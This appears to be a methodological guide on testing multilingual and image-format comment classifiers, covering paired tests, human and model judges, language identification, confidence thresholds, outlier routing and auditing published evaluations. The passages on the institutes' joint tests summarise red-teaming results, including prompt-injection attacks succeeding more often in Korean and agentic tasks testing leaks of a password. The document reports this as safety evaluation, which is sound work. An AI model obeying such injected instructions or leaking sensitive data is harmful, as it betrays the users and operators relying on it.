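Worst-group accuracy is easy to misread when the groups are small. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate in each of ten languages and the team tests it on 20 comments per language. There is a 54% chance that it will score 85% or lower in at least one language by chance alone. The team should report the number of comments in the worst group and retest that group with new comments before deciding that the model has a problem with that language.

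### Testing the same comment in several forms

If a classifier gets 95% of English comments right but only 80% of Spanish ones, the language may not be the cause. People who write in Spanish may raise issues that are harder to classify. In a paired test, the team keeps the content the same by giving the classifier each comment in several forms.

1. Draw 100 typed English comments and agree on the correct label for each.
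2. Have a translator put them into Spanish. A second Spanish speaker then labels the translations without seeing the English, and the translator fixes any comment whose label changed.
3. Print the English comments and photograph them with ordinary phones.
4. Run all three versions with the same model, prompt and settings.
5. Compare the results comment by comment.

Suppose the classifier is right on 83 comments in both languages, right on 12 only in English, right on two only in Spanish, and wrong on three in both. Its accuracy is 95% in English and 85% in Spanish. The evidence for a difference comes from the 14 comments it got right in only one language. If language made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to be right in English or in Spanish, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only 1.3% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test.

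The photographs isolate the effect of format in the same way. If the team also photographs the Spanish translations, it can see whether comments that are both in Spanish and on paper cause more errors than it would expect from the separate results.

A paired test leaves out much of what makes real comments difficult. A professional translator writes standard Spanish, without the misspellings, dialect and English words that commenters use, and a photographed printout contains no handwriting. Translations also can't include concerns that only Spanish speakers raised. The test therefore works best alongside a stratified sample of real comments. If accuracy is 85% on the translations and 80% on real Spanish comments, the five-point difference may come from how people write or what they write about, although samples of this size can't reliably measure a difference this small.

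### The institutes' joint tests

The largest public exercises of this kind are three joint tests that compare languages, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and its original name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| Joint test | Languages | Models | Tasks | Grading |
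|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | 14 | Llama 3.1 405B | Exam questions | Automated |
| Second, by February 2025 | 10 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful or sensitive requests | One language model and human annotators |
| Third, published in January 2026 | 9 | Two unnamed models that use software tools | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Two language models and human annotators |

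None of the three papers tested image versions or asked a model to label public comments, so their percentages don't predict how well a comment classifier will work. The difficulties they report still apply to anyone who compares results across languages.

#### Differences caused by the test setup

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that Llama did better in English than in any other language in the pilot, and much better than in Yoruba or Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have contributed to the gap.

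Institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave Llama the same school arithmetic problems in English. Their first results differed by more than five percentage points because their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on how many tokens it could write. Fixing this raised the score in Singapore's test from 89.9% to 96.2%. In languages that need more tokens per sentence, the effect of a low token limit could easily be mistaken for weaker ability in the language.

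The network has since completed its first best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to keep model settings and scoring comparable between evaluations (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

#### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes the second test. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model ignore its instructions. They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

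On average, human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language was within about 10–15% of English.

The two models' overall results in French were within about one point of their English results, but both did 8 to 10 points worse in French on prompt injection and 6 to 8 points better on requests for private information. The second difference is weak evidence because that category had only 36 prompts, so the difference comes from two or three answers per model.

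The Korean team compared prompt injections pair by pair. In 127 pairs, the model's behaviour actually differed between the languages: 98 attacks worked only in Korean and 29 only in English. If language made no difference, a split this uneven would be extremely unlikely, even after accounting for both models receiving the same prompts. The team excluded 19 other pairs in which the Korean attack seemed to succeed and the English one to fail only because the graders had judged them differently. A simple comparison of success rates would have included those pairs and made the models look even more vulnerable in Korean.

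Translation changed the difficulty of some prompts. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a more innocent-sounding request to "copy" it. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, although people often chat in a substantially different informal variety. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright for the Cantonese annotator, who was applying Canadian law, under which the poem is out of copyright.

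Some answers also passed for the wrong reason. The Telugu annotator marked many answers harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. One model answered over 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score is weak evidence of how safely it writes Telugu. Comment classifiers need to be checked for the same problem, because a model that can't read a comment may answer "no" to every question and still be right whenever the true answer is "no".

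Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's team graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. People who know a language can find problems in the results, but they have more influence if they also help design the test.

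#### Models that carry out tasks

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third test, in which the institutes replaced Cantonese and Malay with Hindi and gave each of two models 156 tasks per language. One task asked the model to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The overall rate of safe behavior was slightly higher in English, but only because of one of the models.

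Seah and colleagues warn that 156 tasks are too few for firm conclusions, since a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks. Translation was harder than in the earlier tests because the institutes also had to translate parts of the software tools. If a name changed in the task but not in the tool, the model could fail for a reason unrelated to its knowledge of the language.

### Getting reliable human labels

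These calculations all assume that the human labels are correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to have a 5% error rate, and testing it on more comments will not lower that figure.

The best labellers are native speakers who know the dialect and spelling the commenters use. They should work from the original comment, including any photograph, because a translation may already contain the mistake the test is meant to find. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) used three native speakers for each language, which allows a majority decision when two disagree.

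In the second joint test, one person graded all the Farsi answers and one graded all the Telugu answers, so nobody could measure how often a second native speaker would have disagreed. Four people reviewed Korean answers. They disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Korean team suggested using several grades instead of only "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

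The share of labels on which two people agree can be misleading when one label is rare, because they will often agree by chance. If 90% of comments don't mention damp, two people who each answer "no" at random 90% of the time will agree on 82% of comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 90% of these comments, kappa is (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

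Annotators should not see the classifier's answer before giving their own, because it may influence them. In the second joint test, annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the automated grader had judged it. For the third test, the institutes moved the automated grades out of the main annotation sheet.

Labellers in different languages may also apply different standards. Two answers about disabling copyright protection had similar content, but the French annotator decided that one gave usable instructions and the English annotator decided that the other didn't. A bilingual person can check for this by labelling some comments in both languages. An agency that has only one Tigrinya translator can ask her to relabel some comments a few weeks later without seeing her earlier labels. This measures her consistency, but it won't catch a mistake she makes both times.

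### Using a language model as the judge

Human labels are expensive, so many evaluators use a second language model, called a judge, to check the first one's answers. But both models may get the same comments wrong, because they were probably trained on similar text, with plenty of English and little Tigrinya. If a classifier mistakes a sarcastic Spanish comment for praise and the judge does too, the judge will mark the wrong label as correct.

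In the example with 10,000 comments, the classifier mislabels 40 of the 200 Spanish ones. If the judge makes the same mistake on 30 of those and no other mistakes, it will report only 10 errors. Measured accuracy in Spanish will then be 95%, the same as in English, instead of the true 80%.

The judge in the second joint test came from a different model family than the two models it graded, but it still missed many unacceptable answers. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model.

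| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, accepted by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers rejected by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable according to people | 79.8% | 92.5% |
| Acceptable according to the judge | 89.8% | 97.3% |

For Model 2, the judge and the people disagreed on only 19 of 400 answers, or 4.8%. Yet the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers, the ones the test was meant to find. A low disagreement rate can hide a judge's failures, just as high overall accuracy can hide a classifier's.

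Across all tasks, disagreement between the judge and people was highest in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), and it was at most 5% in four of the ten languages. These rates should be interpreted carefully because annotators judged both whether an answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The overall rate for French is 8.3%, but the French team reports only 3% disagreement about acceptability and 8% about refusals in the tasks where it compared them.

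Disagreements were most common over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted. Other errors depended on the language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the answer. It also rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, in which he had a Western name.

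Disagreement was greater in the third test, at 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. It was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. Both judges were usually more lenient than people but stricter in Mandarin, so an operator can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount in every language.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes that a reliable judge should give consistent verdicts on the same material in different languages. A paired test can check this with little effort. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so some human labels are still necessary.

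An operator can use a small number of human labels to correct a judge's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the agency later receives 2,000 Spanish comments, and the judge approves 1,800 of the classifier's labels and rejects 200. Spanish speakers check a random 100 from each group and find that 12 of the approved labels and 90 of the rejected ones are wrong. The estimated number of wrong labels is then (1,800 × 12%) + (200 × 90%) = 396, so the error rate is about 20%, twice the judge's figure of 10%. If the Spanish speakers had checked only the rejected labels, they would have missed the estimated 216 errors that the judge approved. The agency has to repeat the check in each language, because the correction for Spanish doesn't apply to Vietnamese.

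## Detecting outlier inputs and deciding who or what should handle them

A labelled sample shows how often a classifier fails on Spanish comments or photographs, but new inputs arrive without correct labels. The pipeline therefore has to detect outliers from the input itself or the model's output. It can then decline to use the model's label (abstention) and send the input to another process or a person (routing).

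### Checks on the file and its text

The checks that take the least compute run before any model does, starting with the file type. Anyone can rename a file, so software should read its first few bytes instead of trusting the extension. A PDF, for instance, begins with "%PDF". This check reliably finds photographs, but it can't distinguish a PDF of typed text from one of scanned pages, and it misses a chart pasted into a Word file.

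The second check is the length of the extracted text. When Najera and colleagues looked for duplicate letters, they used an attachment's text only if it had more than 50 characters, and otherwise used the typed comment. That rule would catch all 13 of their failed scans, which yielded about 15 characters each. But if it were applied to typed comments, it would also flag "I oppose this rule.", which is complete at 19 characters. A long scan with one typed cover page would pass. It is safer to apply a minimum only to attachments and to check each page separately.

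A third check counts unreadable characters. When software can't decode part of a file, it often inserts a replacement mark, usually a question mark in a black diamond. Text decoded with the wrong encoding also contains recognizable sequences, such as "mÃ¡s" for the Spanish word "más". A common mistake is to treat every character outside the basic English set as unreadable, which would flag every comment in Tigrinya script. The check also misses errors that leave the text readable, like the lost "not" in the tenant's letter.

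### Language identification

Language-identification software usually counts short runs of characters, such as "th" and "ing", which are common in English, or "ción", which is common in Spanish. A small classifier, trained on text in known languages, uses these counts to pick the most likely language. This is easier when languages use different scripts. For example, a few letters are enough to distinguish Hindi from Urdu when people write each in its own script.

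Romanized text removes that advantage. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word for "complete" that speakers of both Hindi and Urdu type as "sampoorn", "samporan" or "sampuran". On a test of Indian languages, the best earlier systems were nearly 99% accurate on native scripts but only just over 80% on romanized text. The researchers raised accuracy on romanized text to 92.2%, mainly by training a simple classifier on text with varied spellings. But in a related test without one of their data sources, their improved system recognized only 64.6% of romanized Urdu sentences.

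They did not test Tigrinya but suggest doing so in future work. Most of these tools also have to choose from a fixed list of languages. A tool with no romanized Tigrinya in its training data will still return some language, and an operator can't predict which one.

Clean test data make language identification tools look better than they are. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular tools on 373,230 lines of web text, labeled by volunteers, in 109 languages and language varieties. On the languages each tool covers, average F1 ranged from 43.5 to 79.3, with most tools in the 60s. GlotLID, which covers the most languages, scored 68.6 on this text and 96.5 on a set of professional translations, though the two sets contain different languages.

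A large language model can't easily replace a dedicated language identifier such as GlotLID. On a combined test of 76 widely covered languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. GlotLID's lead may be partly due to overlap between its training data and the test, but it also costs far less to run.

Short text gives language-identification software less evidence. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than 10 characters because identifying their language was not a meaningful task. They also used a tool to remove stray English lines, but had to exempt five languages, including Irish, Shona and Nigerian Pidgin, because the tool misclassified too many of their lines as English. In a comment pipeline, the same error would group a Nigerian Pidgin comment with the English ones, where nobody would look for it.

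A message that mixes languages has no single correct language label. *ILID* (2025), which covers Indian languages, notes that mixing makes it hard for traditional tools to identify even the main language. *IndicTriMix* (2026) adds that abbreviations, slang and romanized spelling further blur the boundaries between languages.

The classifier needs a separate test on such text. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested systems that choose how to handle a request, using 156 romanized or mixed-language examples. A multilingual system was right on 79.5% of them, but on only 73% of those in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits. Further training raised the best score to 96.2%, but one system with that score was right on only 73.6% of text in native scripts, so an operator should report the two results separately.

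Given these error rates, a language label is accurate enough for routing a comment but not for deleting it. Benton and colleagues point out that filters based on the software's confidence are more likely to remove text in languages that are harder to identify. The pipeline should put very short text, mixed text and low-confidence results in an "uncertain" group for a person to review.

### Signals from the model

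The checks described so far find kinds of input that the operator already expects. To find unexpected kinds, researchers use the model's own output or internal calculations. Four methods are common, and none directly measures whether a label is right.

#### Highest class probability

A classifier computes a score *z* for each category and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For an input *x* and a category *c*:

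p(c | x) = exp(z_c) ÷ Σₖ exp(z_k)

confidence(x) = the largest p(c | x)

Suppose the scores for "supports", "opposes" and "unclear" are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the confidence is 0.66. If the operator has set a threshold of 0.9, the pipeline sends the comment to a person.

The weakness is that the probabilities cover only the listed categories. If someone submits a recipe, the three probabilities still add up to 1, and one of them may be high.

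A prompted language model has a similar figure, the probability it gives to the token for its answer. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a test of this figure in a tool that uses language models to check whether each consultation response mentions a given theme. The model gave a probability near 1 to every true-or-false answer the team tested, including those that human reviewers judged wrong. The team had expected lower probabilities on the answers that reviewers disagreed with. A rule that sends answers to a person when this probability is low would therefore send almost none.

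The department explains that the probability describes the next token, given the prompt. When the prompt allows only "True" or "False", a value near 1 means that the model was almost certain to write "True", not that the theme is almost certain to be in the response. The team abandoned these probabilities as a measure of uncertainty and instead gave users confidence intervals for how common each theme was. Those intervals help readers interpret the totals, but they don't identify which responses need checking.

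Other evidence is more favourable for token probabilities. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that they remained useful under a stricter evaluation, while the confidence that models stated in words did not. How useful they are probably depends on the model, the prompt and the task. An operator can check by comparing the probabilities of the model's right and wrong labels on the gold set. If both groups average 0.99, no threshold will separate them.

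Developers now also sell "decision models" trained to return a probability for each option. These give more varied probabilities, but a threshold chosen in English doesn't work equally well in other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 of these models on matched questions in 14 languages. In the other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A threshold that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English gave 93.4% accuracy in Spanish, 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil.

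Rankings based on English tests were a poor guide to the loss. Most of the models were built on one of two general models, Google's Gemma 4 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8. All eight built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, and the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Accuracy barely changed when models identified a text's topic but fell sharply when they judged what it implied or whether it was toxic. A threshold for sorting comments by topic may therefore carry over to Spanish better than one for judging stance.

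#### Distance from the training examples

A model turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. If the training examples in each category form a cluster in these numbers, an unusual input may lie far from every cluster. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x, c) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here f(x) is the list of numbers for the input, μ_c is the average list for the training examples in category c, and Σ describes how widely the numbers spread around those averages and how they vary together. The software calculates the distance to every category and flags the input if the smallest distance exceeds a threshold. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses this formula to flag unfamiliar messages to a chatbot, with "safe" and "unsafe" as its two categories.

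Σ is used to measure each difference relative to the usual spread. Suppose there are only two numbers, which vary independently. The first typically differs from its average by 1 and the second by 10. An input that is 5 away from the average on only the first number has a distance of 5, while one that is 5 away on only the second has a distance of 0.5.

The Mahalanobis method works only if the clusters exist, an assumption that *ReMaD* (2026) spells out. A related method, nearest neighbours, measures the distance to individual examples instead of averages, so it takes longer when there are many examples. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the Mahalanobis method's success varied a lot between image classifiers, partly because the overall size of the numbers varied, and that rescaling every list of numbers to the same overall size helped. *AP-OOD* (2026) cautions that adapting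 such methods from images to text is not straightforward and that researchers have explored it relatively little.

Outlier detection is also hard to apply in practice because operators generally can't see a commercial language model's internal numbers, and a prompted model has no training examples for the agency's categories. An operator can instead run a small open model alongside the main one and use a few thousand past comments as the reference set. This shows which comments are unlike past ones, but not which labels are wrong. A Spanish comment may be far from the English ones and still get the right label, while the letter that lost the word "not" would be close to hundreds of ordinary comments even if its label were wrong.

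#### Repeated answers and stated confidence

An operator can ask the model the same question several times and use the share of identical answers as a measure of confidence. If a model answers "yes" seven times out of ten, the agreement is 70%. The method works with any model, but it multiplies the cost. Agreement also depends on the temperature setting, since at a low temperature a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency alone doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

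Asking the model how confident it is uses fewer resources, but *Evaluation Pitfalls* found that stated confidence tends to cluster at a few values, which leaves few useful thresholds to choose from. Confident wording is also unreliable. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with strong certainty were wrong.

Both signals can get worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined them by taking the most common of several answers and averaging the confidence the model stated when it gave that answer. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of questions and 30.5 points on out-of-distribution ones. Extra training reduced the gaps to 9.7 and 18.2 points.

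Researchers have not settled which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached different conclusions and shows that the top-ranked signal can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same. An operator should therefore test the signals on a labelled sample that includes outliers and keep the one that finds the most errors for a given amount of human reading.

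### Disagreement between models

Different models sometimes give the same comment different labels, and an operator can use those differences to decide which comments people should read. Najera and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on their 1,260 comments about food shops. In the first test, each model decided whether each comment supported or opposed the rule, and described the comment's main argument in one or two words of the model's choosing.

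The models were about equally accurate on stance, averaging between 92.7% and 95.6% on 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. The themes they produced differed much more. Mistral produced an average of 137 different themes per run, while GPT-5.4 produced 237. When a shop worker objected that minimum stock rules would make food spoil, GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Gemini labelled it "inventory waste", and the other two labelled it "small business impact". An agency that checked only stance would not know that its choice of model affected which arguments appeared in its summary.

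In a second test, the models had to choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had written for the same comments. The table shows how often the four models agreed.

| Outcome for a comment | Free choice of theme | 17 set categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four models chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| The models split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| The models chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
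| The models disagreed on stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The fixed categories reduced disagreement, but accuracy on themes was still only 41% to 70%, depending on the model. Najera and colleagues argue that the categories suppressed differences in interpretation without resolving them. Many comments contain several arguments, and a model that has to choose one category leaves out the other arguments.

They propose keeping every model's label and sending people to the comments on which the models differ. They tried this on 40 comments, ten from each row of the table. An annotator first labelled the comments without seeing any model's answer, then saw the models' labels with supporting quotations and could revise. The annotator changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea that a model had raised, and the other nine matched none of the models' original ideas. This suggests that the models'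 labels can prompt a closer reading, but the study had one annotator and didn't measure whether the revised labels were better.

The method saves time only if the models agree on most comments. When the models can choose any theme, an agency would have to read almost everything. With set categories, it could start with the 110 comments on which the models disagreed about stance and the 156 on which they chose three or four different themes. Together these make up 21% of the total.

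#### Why agreeing models can be wrong together

Models often make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is right than it would be if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

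*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern, in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. However, the Department for Transport found that a majority vote improved its sorting of responses into themes.

Models may also make the same error on an outlier input because they all receive the same damaged text. Four models that read "I do support the proposed rule" will agree that the tenant supports it, although her letter said the opposite. Comparing the models' answers can't reveal an extraction error made before they received the text. People should therefore also check a random sample of the comments on which the models agree, using the original files.

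### How much a detector sends to people

When a system can abstain, its coverage is the share of all inputs it accepts and handles automatically, and its selective error is the error rate among those accepted inputs. A stricter threshold usually reduces both, so either figure is misleading without the other.

The 10,000 comments in the earlier example included 250 outliers, 200 in Spanish and 50 image-only. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the outliers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,750 comments.

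| Group | Sent to people | Handled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 225 | 25 |
| Ordinary English comments | 195 | 9,555 |
| **Total** | **420** | **9,580** |

Coverage is 95.8%, and 420 comments are sent to people. Nearly half of these are ordinary comments, because ordinary comments are so numerous that wrongly flagging only 2% of them still produces many false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary comments, people would have to read 713 comments. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 98% would add only 20 to the original 420.

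If the classifier is equally accurate on flagged and unflagged comments of the same kind, the error rate among accepted comments is about 5.1%, compared with 5.6% when the classifier labelled everything. The classifier would have mislabelled 70 of the 250 outliers, and after the 420 readings only about seven of those errors remain. The overall rate falls only slightly because the other 478 or so errors are on ordinary English comments, which an outlier detector isn't designed to find.

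The 90% can also hide differences between kinds of outlier. A detector that found all 200 Spanish comments but only half of the image-only ones would have the same overall rate. The operator should therefore measure detection separately for each kind. A random sample of accepted comments is poorly suited to this, because 300 of them would contain fewer than one missed outlier on average. It is easier to run known examples through the pipeline and count how many it flags. If it flags all of 59 varied photographs, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar ones.

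Reviewers at the Department for Transport said that checking the tool's themes took them an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, with individual estimates from 45 minutes to five hours. At the average rate, an agency would need about 11 hours to check 420 comments. Photographs and Spanish comments may take longer, and the Spanish comments need a reader who knows the language.

### One threshold, unequal treatment

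A confidence threshold also affects who gets an automatic answer. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial decision models and accepted an answer only if its probability was at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly classified a request for the time in three languages, but its answer had a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Only the English speaker would have received an automatic answer.

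| Model | English coverage | Swahili coverage | Javanese coverage | Highest error rate among accepted answers, any language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 8.1% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 7.0% |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.2% |

The accepted answers were mostly right in every language, so the main problem was unnecessary human work. With gpt-6-luna, the threshold rejected correct answers to 32% of all Swahili requests, compared with 22% in English. Results were worse on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, 29% of gpt-6-luna's accepted answers in Urdu were wrong, the highest rate of any language.

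A separate threshold for each language helps control errors but doesn't equalize coverage. When Yao and colleagues set each threshold to allow 5% errors, English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average for other languages. In the decision models that Du and colleagues tested, bringing accepted Tamil answers back to 95% accuracy cut coverage to 60%, compared with 85% in English. The operator also needs labelled examples in each language. About 200 were enough in Du and colleagues' experiment to bring accuracy close to the target on average.

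The examples used to set a threshold should come from real comments or human translations. On two tests, the same models scored higher on text translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items. A threshold set with machine-translated comments may therefore be too low for what people actually write.

Lower coverage isn't always a disadvantage. A Swahili speaker whose comment goes to a competent human reader may get a more accurate label than an English speaker does, and a two-week delay doesn't harm her if the agency hasn't finished its analysis. But a benefits recipient could lose her appeal because of the same delay. If no reader knows Swahili, the comment may wait in a queue.

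*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain when it is unsure generally raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gap between groups. It also found that abstention works better when the model is equally accurate on all groups to begin with. Operators should report coverage (the share of inputs the model accepts), errors among accepted inputs, and waiting time for each language and format.

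### Choosing where to send an input

A flagged input needs to go to someone or something that can deal with the reason it was flagged. The table compares five options, and its entries on cost and delay are rough guides.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, then classify | Low per comment, plus a bilingual reader for checks | Seconds, longer with checks | Can even out coverage, but errors fall on speakers of low-resource languages |
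| OCR | Low per page, plus a person to resolve doubtful readings | Seconds, longer with checks | Works less well for handwriting and some non-Latin scripts |
| Specialist model | High to build, low per comment | Weeks or months to build, then seconds | Helps only groups with enough labelled examples |
| Human review | Highest per comment | Hours to weeks | Usually the best reading, if the reader knows the language |
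| Ask the sender to resubmit | Low for the operator, because the sender does the work | Days to weeks | Excludes people who can't be reached or can't easily send another copy |

Translation has the best recent evidence as a way to reduce unequal coverage. When Yao and colleagues translated each request into English before classifying it, English's lead at the 0.9 threshold fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points among requests that a model got right in both versions. English still had higher coverage when the researchers held errors to 5% in every language. The requests were short commands to a voice assistant, so a long complaint about a landlord may lose more in translation.

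OCR suits photographed letters, and a specialist model suits a steady stream of similar inputs. The operator can also pass difficult inputs from a small general model to a larger one. This saves money, but *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that calibration is poorer outside English, so confidence may not be a reliable guide to which inputs to pass on.

Asking the sender for a new copy is reasonable when a file is too corrupt to open. It is a poor solution for a legible handwritten letter or a comment in Spanish, because the sender has done nothing wrong and the operator can find someone to read it. Some people comment anonymously and can't be contacted, and others may not own a scanner or may see the request after the deadline. When the agency does ask for a new copy, it should keep the original in the record, accept a replacement after the deadline, and count the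 people who never reply.

For the 10,000 comments, the routing rules could be as follows.

1. Compare two transcripts of each image-only comment, as with the tenant's letter, and have a person read the original if they differ or the image contains more than text.
2. Label Spanish comments twice, as in the housing consultation, and give a Spanish speaker every comment whose two labels differ.
3. Send comments with an uncertain language or damaged text to an analyst, who opens the original file and chooses the next step.
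4. Ask the sender for another copy only if the analyst can't open or read the file.
5. Have people check a random sample from every automatic route, including the ordinary English comments.

Under these rules, the two automatic routes would label some of the 225 detected outliers, so people would not have to read them all. However, any error that both transcripts or both labels share would get through. The agency could read every image-only comment if there were only 50, but for 5,000 it would probably need the automatic route, and would first have to measure that route's error rate on a labelled sample.

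## Judging a published evaluation by what it left out

An agency choosing a comment-analysis tool usually has to rely on a test that someone else ran, often the tool's developer. The headline result is typically a single score, and the test may have included no photographed letters or Spanish-language comments.

### Six things to look for

A reader can check most evaluations in an hour or two by noting six things.

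1. **The people the system will serve.** List the languages and formats they use, from an inventory of inputs if there is one. The other five checks depend on this list.
2. **The inputs in the test.** Find out who wrote them, in what language, and whether the tool received original files or text that somebody had already extracted.
3. **The exclusions.** Look for filters in the methods and appendices, and for a count of what each one removed.
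4. **The human reference.** Find out who supplied the correct answers, whether they read the original files, and whether they saw the tool's answers first.
5. **Results by kind of input.** Look for separate scores for each language and format on the list, with the number of examples behind each.
6. **Changes since the test.** Compare the model, prompt and extraction software in the test with those in use now.

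If an evaluation doesn't mention one of these, the reader should write "not reported" and ask the developer. The developer may have tested Spanish without publishing the result, or perhaps nobody wrote in Spanish.

### What the tests contained

The UK Department for Transport has used its tool on about 200,000 consultation responses. The tool proposes a list of themes, which staff review, and then labels each response with the themes it mentions. To test the labelling, the department compared the tool's labels with human ones on 11 questions and about 9,100 responses, and got an F1 of 0.75. Only 600 of those responses came from a real consultation. Paid participants recruited through Prolific wrote the other 8,500 or so, in answers that averaged 30 to 40 words.

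This choice of material didn't necessarily raise the tool's scores, since F1 averaged about 0.82 on the three real questions and 0.72 on the other eight. But a test on short survey answers doesn't measure how the tool handles a scanned letter, and the department doesn't mention attachments.

The tool has processed one set of responses written in another language, 377 answers in Ukrainian to a transport survey of Kharkiv residents. Government translators put the answers into English first, which was sensible, and the tool's F1 was 0.94 on a sample of 120. That score measures how well the tool labels professional translations, so it doesn't show how well the tool would label the original Ukrainian.

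Consult is a similar tool for use across the UK government, built by the Incubator for AI. *Consult*, an official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in May 2025, lists the data type as "Text" and the input as a list of free-text answers. It doesn't mention attachments or responses in languages other than English. The version it describes apparently took only text, but an agency could have extracted the text of attachments beforehand or had staff read them. The tool may have changed since.

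Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures and reported an F1 of 0.76 in *Consult Evaluation*. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a much larger Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and reports an F1 of 0.816. The Department for Transport also cites scores of 0.79 and 0.82 from a call for evidence about the water sector.

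Two US studies come closer to the mixture that agencies receive. In one, *Not Your Typical Government Tipline*, Majumder, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort tips about environmental violations for the EPA. They used 19,109 tips in multiple languages but don't report results by language. The model's only input was the free-text description, and they don't mention attachments.

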